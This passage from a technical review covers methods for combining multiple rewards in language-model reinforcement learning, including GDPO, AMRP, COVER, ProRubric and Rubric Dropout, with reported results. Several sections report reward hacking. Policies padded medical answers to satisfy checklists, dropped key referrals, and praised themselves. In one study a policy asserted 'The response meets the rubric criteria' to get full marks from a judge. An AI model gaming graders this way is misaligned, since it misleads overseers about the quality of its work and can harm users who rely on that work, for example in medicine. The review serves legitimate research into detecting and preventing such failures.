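The transform also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. An extra raw point adds about 0.43 to the transformed score on B's weak aspect but less than 0.01 on its strong one. Suppose one answer has a 99.9% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99% chance. With a KL penalty of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the model producing the first answer rather than the second by ten, while training on transformed scores raises those odds by only 1%. A learned reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably, so training on raw scores would amplify its errors.

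The developer's choice of reference acts partly as a weight, since a higher reference keeps an aspect influential for longer. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They trained a small PaLM 2 model against two reward models of 220 million parameters each. When a separate evaluator model scored the results, the transformed sum beat the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty.

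The doubtful assumption is that the aspects are independent. Suppose "helpful" and "correct" scores both reflect one general impression, and an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each. Its chance of being good on both is then also 50%, but the formula multiplies the two probabilities and gives 25%, because it counts the same impression twice.

#### Constraints

*Safe RLHF* trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the objective as

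maximise average reward − β × KL, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which trains the policy on reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds τ and falls when the cost drops below it. The policy is still trained on a weighted sum at each step, but the developer sets an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm searches for the weight that achieves it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses fixed weights for aspects that can be traded off and learned multipliers for those that must meet a limit.

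*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, so developers can set thresholds for how often a behaviour occurs instead of tuning weights by hand. The method normalises the rewards separately before combining them, because otherwise the spread of a raw reward would change the effect of its multiplier.

A limit on average cost can allow serious failures. If a harmless answer has a cost of −1 and a dangerous one has a cost of 9, a policy that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten has an average cost of 0 and meets a limit of 0. *Safe RLHF* first wrote the constraint for every possible answer, but used the average instead because it could not guarantee the stricter version. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that the Lagrangian method's guarantees hold only on average, so the final policy may break the limit. It replaces the changing multiplier with a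 fixed penalty that applies whenever the expected cost exceeds the limit, but a policy could still meet that limit while giving a few dangerous answers.

Developers can also limit a reward that has become too high to trust. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that trains trial policies, finds the point beyond which raising the reward further no longer improves the gold reward, and stops the final policy there. The method requires a gold reward, which developers usually lack.

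### Different answers with the same advantage

GRPO can discard more information after the rewards have been added. Suppose each prompt has two answers, scored by two yes-or-no rewards. The answers have totals of 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so both pairs get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and an answer that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as an answer that earns only one.

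Conflicting rewards make this worse. If one answer scores 1 and 0 on two rewards and the other scores 0 and 0.9, their totals differ by only 0.1, but the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to negative covariance between rewards, which shrinks the standard deviation of the total and so magnifies small differences, including noise.

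Adding the rewards also loses information about the separate scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves that this happens with continuous rewards too. If the other answers in the group stay the same, any two sets of scores with the same total get the same advantage. This is fine if the developer is indifferent between the two sets, but it is a fault when the weights do not express what the developer wants, or when the policy can reach one kind of answer much more easily than the other.

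#### How GDPO works

Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, proposed group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) in January 2026. It changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the normalised values for each answer, with weights if desired.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the advantages.

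In the example with two yes-or-no rewards, the pair with totals of 0 and 1 gets ±0.71 after the second step, and the pair with totals of 0 and 2 gets ±1.41. The batch step rescales both pairs together and keeps the difference between them.

GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. If three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one aspect and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the normalised values for the two aspects are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

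Separate normalisation also makes the trade-off between rewards vary from prompt to prompt. If 8 answers in a group of 16 are correct, the gap between correct and incorrect answers after the first step is about 1.9. If 15 of the 16 meet a length limit, the gap between answers that meet it and the one that misses it is 4. On that prompt, missing the limit counts about twice as much as being wrong, although the developer gave both rewards the same weight.

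#### Tests by its developers and by others

Liu and colleagues tested each method on tool calling and averaged the results of five runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2, but in their test it produced 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

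In mathematics, they gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
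| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both aims, but every trained model was less accurate than before training, so the length reward still reduced accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, and on the other mathematics tests the differences for the two larger models were small, with neither method consistently better. On code with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by 1 to 3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were similar and GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs.

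Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, combined a learned preference reward with a yes-or-no checklist. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. But Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *DVAO* a collapse with GDPO on mathematics tasks.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base: accuracy | Within length limit | Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Correct format |
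|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 47.8% | 0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 58.4% | 76.4% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 44.3% | 68.0% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 63.0% | 79.2% |

Normalising the rewards separately did not cause the collapse by itself, because the version without the batch step did about as well as the plain sum. The tests also come from work on a rival method, and GDPO might have done better with other settings. Still, GDPO's results ranged from slightly better than the plain sum's to far worse, so it is not a safe default.

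Jiang and colleagues describe DVAO as giving more weight to rewards with a higher variance. Their formula simplifies to

advantage = Σ wₖ(rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / Σ wₖσₖ,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k in the group. The top line is the same as for a plain weighted sum, so within a prompt DVAO preserves the sum's trade-off between rewards, including the extra influence of the widest spread. Only the denominator differs, and it does not shrink when rewards conflict. In the example with totals of 1 and 0.9, the advantages fall from ±0.71 to about ±0.04. DVAO's gains therefore suggest that some of the harm blamed on adding rewards comes from magnifying near-ties.

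#### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because the length reward was so much easier to earn. The share rose clearly only when the weight on length was lowered to 0.25.

A conditional reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if the answer is also correct, worked better. With GDPO, switching to this reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length had a steadier effect under the conditional reward.

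*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log of training experiments, gives similar advice after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline. It recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of normalising them alongside it. One of the four ran out of memory, so the log is weak evidence against GDPO. The advice also assumes that one aspect clearly matters most, which is true of correctness in mathematics but less so of empathy and candour in conversation.

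### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The easier format and length rewards must together have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

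Each reward worked correctly, but their sum could rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earned 2 points, while a correct answer that was too long and badly formatted earned 1. Once most answers in a group were short and wrong, the policy had few correct ones left to learn from.

#### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward i it keeps running estimates of the average μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. With softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function that stays positive, it calculates

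- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (average of all μ − μᵢ))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ
- lack of progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ).

These are the default settings. Each weight is proportional to Sᵢ × Vᵢ × Pᵢ, and the weights average 1.

If three yes-or-no rewards have steady averages of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the others about 0.14 each. The short wrong answer now scores 0.27 and the correct but untidy one 2.73.

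The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics tests. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version shown here favours rewards that have recently improved.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
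| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics, while training with AMRP made it better. But AMRP's format and length scores were about 24 points lower than with fixed weights, and its average across accuracy, format and length was also lower, at 66.8 against 75.4. AMRP is the better choice only if accuracy matters most, as it usually does in mathematics.

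The comparison also doesn't show how much the changing weights contribute. With fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, the short wrong answer is less attractive than with equal weights, but it still earns 1.5, the same as the correct untidy one. Comparing AMRP with a larger fixed weight on accuracy, or with a conditional reward, would be a harder test.

The training algorithm also matters. With fixed equal weights, accuracy was 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, far above GRPO's 37.5. AMRP raised the GDPO and PPO scores to 57.2 and 57.8. In this test, GDPO helped in mathematics, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' result with a different model.

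On open-ended prompts, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM to score answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. AMRP raised the average score by only about half a point out of 100 for each of two models. Yuan and colleagues think the gain was small partly because the scores are strongly correlated, which leaves little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also supplied the training rewards, so the result does not show that people would prefer the answers.

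### Interference between objectives

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied how common this failure is. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than a noise threshold and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves.

Their main theorem concerns one small training step that raises the total reward s while keeping the new policy close to the current one. For a step of size η, the average of objective m changes by approximately

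η × average over prompts of Cov(rₘ, s),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's own answers. An objective improves if the answers with high totals also tend to score well on it. For a weighted sum, the covariance is

Cov(rₘ, s) = Σ wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ).

Suppose 10% of answers are correct, which gives accuracy a variance of 0.09, and accuracy's covariance is −0.05 with format and −0.06 with length. With equal weights, these three numbers add up to −0.02, so accuracy falls. Doubling accuracy's weight raises the sum to +0.07, so accuracy rises. The covariances can also change sign during training as the policy's answers change, so weights that work at the start may fail later.

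#### Nine methods, different models

Lu and Jiang compared their own method of combining objectives with nine others, including fixed weights, a Lagrangian method and methods that combine the gradients of separate objectives. In their main experiment, they used each of the ten methods to train three small models, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, always at the expense of accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B-Base with fixed equal weights. Whether the same rewards are compatible can therefore depend on the model.

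To check that training was not simply unstable, they trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three objectives. The same pattern was extreme in some other tasks. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage score fell from 0.241 to 0.054 while faithfulness rose.

The theorem explains only part of this. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it declined, as the theorem predicts. But accuracy in mathematics and coverage in summaries fell sharply even though their covariances were almost never negative. Lu and Jiang explain that the theorem describes a single step. However, small steps should add up to an improvement if the covariance stays positive at every step, so the real updates or the test prompts probably differ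 from the idealised case in some important way.

Their second theorem suggests why models differ. Training may stall near answers that favour the easy objectives if the model initially gives the best answer very little probability, or if the updates for its individual tokens cancel one another.

#### Raising a weight before an objective falls

The proposed remedy, COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the signal that drives the policy's updates. When a running average of that covariance falls below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a reward's raw weight.

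On the mathematics task with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the results depended on the target for accuracy.

| Target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

A target of 0.15, near the top of the covariance's usual range, did not help. At 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With a target of 0.40, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At such high targets, the method works less like a controller that responds to the covariance than like a schedule that gradually shifts weight to accuracy. This shift did little harm where all objectives were already improving, but it was too slow to prevent the collapse in summaries.

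### Who chooses the weights, and on what evidence

When developers fit weights to overall preferences, as Go and colleagues and Williams did, the raters collectively determine the weights. Other developers choose weights by trial and error. In Fine-Grained RLHF, the three rewards competed during training, and the developers looked for weights under which all three rose. *OneTrans-GSR* tunes its weights as ordinary training settings. A rise in every reward shows that the policy can satisfy several reward models at once, but not that users would accept the trade-off.

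Developers still face this choice with adaptive methods, because each method has priorities built in. AMRP gives more weight to whichever reward lags. That suits mathematics, where accuracy is both the hardest aspect and the most important, but AMRP would also concentrate training on a less important aspect, such as humour, if that lagged. Its volatility term also raises the weight of a reward whose scores vary widely relative to their average, so random error in a judge's scores would raise the weight too. ENCORE, by contrast, gives less weight to rules with widely spread ratings.

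Developers can check weights for mathematics against an answer key, but the evidence for open-ended answers is limited. Williams found no clear difference between policies trained with several aggregation rules, and Yuan and colleagues evaluated their policies with the same reward model they had used to train them. A more convincing test would have people compare answers from policies trained with different weights, on prompts where the aspects conflict.

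## Can a policy exploit the sum?

Choosing weights gets harder as the list of aspects grows, and rubric rewards have the longest lists. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, often written by a language model. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total of its verdicts. Medical checklists often contain 20 to 30 criteria, each much narrower than "factuality" or "relevance". Narrow criteria may be easier to judge consistently, but a long checklist also gives a policy many small ways to raise its score.

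The usual formula is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds criterion i met and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

Under this formula, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones, which is known as compensation. Suppose a checklist gives a weight of 10 to advising urgent care and a weight of 5 to each of eight minor points, such as drinking enough fluids. An answer with the urgent advice and three minor points scores 25 out of 50. An answer without the urgent advice but with six minor points scores 30. Raising the weight on urgent care to 20 would reverse the order (35 against 30 out of 60), but the second answer could still score higher, with 40, by mentioning all eight minor points.

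As with other summed rewards, a criterion's influence can differ from its stated weight. Some judges give a continuous score for each criterion, based on how confident they are that the answer meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much higher a criterion's average score is for answers that meet it than for answers that don't. If this gap is 30 for one criterion and 10 for each of two others, an answer that meets only the first will usually beat one that meets only the other two. Equalising the gaps did not help, and in one test it lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. The paper instead limits how far any single criterion can separate two answers.

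### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions for 300 steps, without a KL penalty. A judge model, Doubao-mini, marked the answers against checklists, and the reward was the weighted sum of its marks.

The researchers then scored the policies in two ways on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. Coverage, the figure that published work usually reports, is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring.

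Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

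The researchers also tested for the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

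#### Length, KL penalty and judges

Length seemed the most likely cause, so the researchers halved the length limit. They also tried a KL penalty and a reweighted version that tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the weight from duplicates and formatting. The table gives averages over three training runs of the smaller model.

| Training on the weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
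|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly changed their appropriateness, although they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The stronger KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

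The decline also appeared with a judge from another developer, GPT-5.6-luna, which scored the untrained model at 33.7 and the trained one at 14.4. Both judges also compared answers without seeing a checklist. Among pairs where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

All of these judges are language models. On existing physician verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65). However, no clinicians rated the trained policies' answers.

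Fine-tuning on example answers from the same source as the checklists had the opposite effect. Each example was the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and its coverage also rose. The criteria are evidently useful for picking out good answers when selection is mild, though the quality of the examples may explain part of this gain.

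### The same criteria, grouped or read together

The researchers next kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the judge applied it. In one version, they sorted the criteria into a few groups and told the judge to pass a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. In another version, whole-list scoring, the judge read the entire checklist and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. This raised appropriateness to 36.7, recovering nearly 40% of the loss.

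Their proposed method, ProRubric, goes further than grouping. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five dimensions, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests, and rewrites each as a short description. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that dimension whatever else it contains. Each dimension gets the combined weight of its criteria:

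dimension score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted average of the dimension scores.

This makes an easy criterion add more to the expected reward when the policy usually meets the other criteria in the same dimension. Suppose a dimension has three criteria of weight w, and the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under a plain sum, this adds 0.1w to the expected total before division by the sum of the weights. Under ProRubric, it adds 0.075w if the policy meets each of the other two half the time, and 0.243w if it meets each of them 90% of the time, assuming independence.

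| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole list, one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the plain sum without losing coverage, but its appropriateness score remained 17.3 points below the untrained model's. A high score on one dimension can still offset a low score on another. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four dimensions with a total weight of 233. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, so an answer that fails to send the user to hospital can still score 75%. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to ProRubric gave a better balance, with 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5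 on coverage.

Requiring every criterion to hold seems to matter less than it should in theory. Partial credit did about as well, as did whole-list scoring, which has no such requirement. In the edited answers, grouping the criteria also removed the gain from naming an item (−0.3 instead of +7.3), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The improvement may therefore come mostly from no longer rewarding superficial additions.

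The effect also varies by subject. The researchers applied four general criteria for appropriateness to policies trained in four domains.

| Domain | Change after training on the weighted sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor scoring the whole list recovered more than 3.2 points, so ProRubric's rewritten descriptions must have mattered there. The science result also depends on which model judges the answers. When comparing whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro strongly preferred those from the policy trained on the weighted sum, while GPT-5.6-luna strongly preferred the untrained model's.

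*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the plain sum in a different way, by arranging the criteria for each question in a graph that shows which depend on others. An answer that recommends the wrong drug, for example, should not earn much credit for explaining the dose clearly. ProRubric's groups express such dependencies more crudely, but they don't require a graph.

### Checklists that mostly ask for more

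Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had reported a similar reversal in May and attributed it partly to the criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science checklists, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different developers then evaluated the results.

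The reversal in medicine occurred even with the strong judge. The three evaluators preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The checklists help explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to whether its claims were true or whether it avoided a fault. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others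 fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They suggest reweighting the criteria, adding penalties for specific faults and updating checklists during training, but tested none of these. Their reward was also a weighted sum, so their experiment can't separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of summing the criteria.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested better criteria. Its system tries to exploit a checklist before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the checklist to catch the fault. In one example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks. After up to seven rounds, the revised checklists picked the better answer in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1%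 for checklists written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. Policies trained on the revised checklists got the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The reward was a plain average of the criteria, so better criteria can help without changing how their scores are combined.

### Judges that give credit too easily

A checklist's reliability also depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three evaluators rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one.

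The most common mistake, accounting for 36% of wrongly credited criteria, was passing a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. Methods like ProRubric may be prone to this mistake because they ask a judge to check many requirements at once.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give an example from science questions. They fine-tuned a model on answers written by a teacher model that could see the checklist, then trained the fine-tuned model on the rubric reward. The policy learned to assert that its answers were complete and correct. One answer described a derivation without carrying it out, included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria", and got full marks.

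By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for such language. The researchers had the same judge regrade these answers, this time telling it not to accept claims of compliance as evidence, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They regraded only flagged answers, so the test doesn't show how the stricter instruction would affect honest ones. In their final evaluation, they required the judge to quote supporting text from the answer. A different first stage largely avoided the problem. When the teacher guided the model word by word through the model's own answers, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

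Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with a deliberately biased judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature (certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout). In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the original score stalled or fell.

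How soon the policy began to exploit a feature depended on how often that feature already occurred in good answers. On HealthBench, it began to exploit blessings at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. Rewarding self-praise reduced performance the most. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

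These runs show that a biased judge is enough to cause reward hacking, but not how much hacking it causes in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the size of the bias. They added the bonus to the total score, so a policy could exploit it just as well if that total came from an overall reward model.

### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) remove a random share of the criteria at each training step, but score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining ones. They don't otherwise change the criteria, the judge or the sum. They reason that a policy benefits less from a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion is often missing.

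In effect, the method deliberately adds noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because it is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. A lead that rests on one criterion therefore gives a less reliable training signal. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains how the method works.

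GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 30% dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
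|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the later average with dropout, so a developer who could run regular checks with the stronger judge would do better to stop training early.

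Most of the medical gains are also small enough to be chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger and more convincing.

Checklists often contain several criteria that measure nearly the same thing, so removing one leaves the others in the reward. Removing similar criteria together improved the reported scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and the comparison between the earlier runs gave the opposite result (25.1 against 26.2). A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than no intervention, scoring 27.0 against 28.2 in medicine.

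### Criteria, judge or sum?

The clinical study allows a rough comparison of two of the explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with the extra criterion | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with the extra criterion | 43.1 |
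| Whole list, one score, with the extra criterion | 44.1 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 |

Adding the missing criterion helped almost as much as grouping the existing ones, and doing both helped more than either alone. This comparison favours the new criterion, which covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The new criterion also worked largely by penalising extra detail, and a second judge found many of its negative verdicts unwarranted. Still, adding it recovered 29% of the loss, so the original choice of criteria was probably part of the problem.

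The experiment does not isolate the effect of summing either. When the researchers grouped the criteria, they asked the judge for one verdict on each group instead of multiplying separate verdicts, which changed the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. Whole-list scoring changed the task even more. A cleaner test would keep the same yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria and compare adding them with multiplying them within groups.

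The study also did not rule out a lenient training judge, since it controlled for the judge only in evaluation. On the untrained model's answers, a judge from the training judge's family marked criteria as met that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet in 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria. After training on the weighted sum, the figure was about 45%. Some of the policy's reward probably came from answers that only a lenient judge would accept.

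The three explanations probably describe parts of the same process. A checklist that omits concision leaves padding unpenalized, a lenient judge scores padding as substance, and a sum lets padding make up for a missing decision. Their relative importance seems to vary. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine, while in the clinical study, changing how the judge applied the criteria recovered a third or more.

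The most direct evidence on whether splitting makes hacking easier comes from a comparison of separate scores with whole-list scoring, which used the same criteria and the same training judge. The policy trained on separate scores did clearly worse in medicine and dialogue. Whole-list scoring is close to an overall judgement informed by a checklist, so this result favours giving the judge a checklist but asking for a single verdict. It does not show that an overall judgement without a checklist would be safer, because the study did not train a policy on one.

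### Do separate scores reveal the problem?

Supporters of decomposition can reply that policies exploit overall rewards too, including through errors shared across an ensemble, and that separate scores at least make the failure visible. Separate scores do reveal the failure when the quality that suffers has its own score and the judge measures it accurately. For example, when fixed weights led to short, wrong answers in mathematics, the developers could see accuracy falling while the total rose.

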